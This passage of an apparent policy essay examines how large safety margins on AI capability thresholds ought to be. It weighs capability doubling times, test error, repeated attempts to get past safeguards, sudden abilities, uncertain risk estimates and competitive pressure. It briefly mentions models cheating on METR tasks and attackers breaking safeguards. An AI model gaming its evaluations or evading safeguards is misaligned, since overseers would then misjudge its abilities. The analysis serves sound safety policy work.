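months before new models use it up. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time of the horizon since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, put it at roughly four months. The AI Security Institute's 2025 report gave about eight months for cyber tasks, as an upper bound.

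| Margin | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 months | 4.0 months | 2.9 months |
| 6 | 20.7 months | 10.3 months | 7.6 months |
| 10 | 26.6 months | 13.3 months | 9.7 months |
| 100 | 53.2 months | 26.6 months | 19.4 months |

When ability grows exponentially, a margin of 100 lasts only twice as long as a margin of 10. This suggests choosing the size by how much time people need. A developer that needs 18 months to build stronger safeguards should start when ability is a factor of 23 below the threshold if ability doubles every four months, or a factor of 71 if it doubles every 89 days. These factors have a clear justification, provided that growth continues at the same rate.

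The margin also has to cover errors in the test. The upper end of METR's interval was 2.2 times the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it was 3.5 times the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol when cheating was counted as failure. If a developer tests every six months and ability doubles every four months, models improve by a factor of 2.8 between tests. Multiplying that by 3.5 to cover test error gives a margin of about 10.

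So a tenfold margin in time horizon has some basis, but it doesn't allow for better elicitation, the dispute over cheating or the time needed to build safeguards. A factor of 2 or 3 would be hard to defend on these figures, and although a factor of 100 might be right, nobody has the data to show it.

### Is AI too different from the other fields?

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey in which 166 experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty (1.38), but they also agreed, less strongly, that thresholds from other industries might not suit AI (0.82).

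The OECD's summary of a discussion at the AI Action Summit gives two reasons for caution. AI systems are new and keep changing, and there are few past incidents to learn from. They can also do so many things that their risks are hard to estimate. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. That is a fair reply about novelty, but it doesn't address the second reason, because a reactor has one main job and an AI model has thousands.

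Unlike the snow load on a roof, someone who wants to misuse a model can search for weak points by trying thousands of requests. If each has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 have a 99.3% chance. A margin based on the average result would be far too small. Attackers with a copy of the model can also improve it cheaply, since the extra training in Davidson and colleagues' survey typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

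Testers can attack the model themselves and measure how much effort it takes to break. The AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, but for some kinds of request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. A developer could therefore apply the margin to effort, for example by requiring safeguards to withstand ten times as many hours of attack as it expects from criminals. This margin protects less once an attacker publishes a method, because others can then use it without repeating the work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, so the expected number of hours would be a rough guess.

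**Abilities may appear suddenly.** If a model goes from useless to dangerous all at once, no test will find it halfway there. Some sudden changes come from how testers score results. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. This steady progress looks like a jump if testers record only completed attacks, but they can apply a margin to it if they record each step.

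When nobody thought to test for an ability, a larger margin may be less useful than another layer of protection, such as monitoring how people use the model and being able to withdraw it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover unexpected abilities after release, and that current tests can't rule out that a model has a particular harmful ability.

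**Estimates of AI risk are so uncertain that any margin reflecting the uncertainty would forbid every model.** *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that prominent researchers disagree widely about the danger, and cites a survey in which about 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Suppose the 90% range for a model's yearly risk runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. A regulator that uses the upper end will reject the model even without an additional factor.

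In this example, the limit and the evidence rule out the model. Someone who wants to release it anyway should argue for a higher limit, or for accepting more than a 5% chance of exceeding the current one. The developer could also add safeguards and show that they cut the risk a thousandfold, or do research that narrows the range. Uncertainty about AI as a whole is larger than uncertainty about one model's ability to do one thing. For example, METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran only from 75 to 350 minutes. A margin on a measurement like this wouldn't forbid everything, but it would leave the link between ability and harm just as uncertain.

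**A numerical margin can give false comfort.** People may treat a model with a tenfold margin as safe, even if the ten was a guess. According to the OECD's summary, numerical thresholds can hide the value judgements behind them. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts were concerned that companies would play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44) and that reliable ways to estimate risk were lacking (1.23). Their average response was zero on whether a model above a risk limit should automatically be kept from release.

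But a margin described only as "appropriate" can give just as much comfort. A developer can reduce the problem by saying what its number is based on. If it chose ten because that would have been enough for 38 of the last 40 models, readers can see that ten would have been too small for the other two. A developer that chose ten out of caution, because it had no data, has a weaker reason, but saying so warns readers not to rely on the number. A regulator could also treat the number as a trigger for closer examination instead of permission to release. This fits the experts' views better, since they agreed strongly (1.49) that a company whose model exceeds a risk limit should examine it further before release.

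**Caution delays benefits and helps careless rivals.** People may die if a margin holds back a useful medical model for a year. Suppose a delay costs $1 billion a month in lost benefits, and a larger margin adds five months, or $5 billion. If the feared accident would cost $500 billion, the larger margin is worth having only if it cuts the chance of that accident by more than one percentage point. It clearly isn't worth having for a model that could at most help with a minor fraud. This is a reason to size the margin according to the harm at stake, as building codes do, and to let developers release a model once its safeguards are ready.

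Competition is a harder problem, because if one company keeps a tenfold margin and its rival keeps none, customers may move to the rival and the public may be no safer. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its promise to pause. The usual solution is to require the same margin of everyone. An aircraft maker doesn't lose sales to a competitor with weaker wings, because the safety factor of 1.5 applies to both. But a national rule doesn't bind developers abroad, and companies that expect foreign competition will press for the smallest margin they can get.
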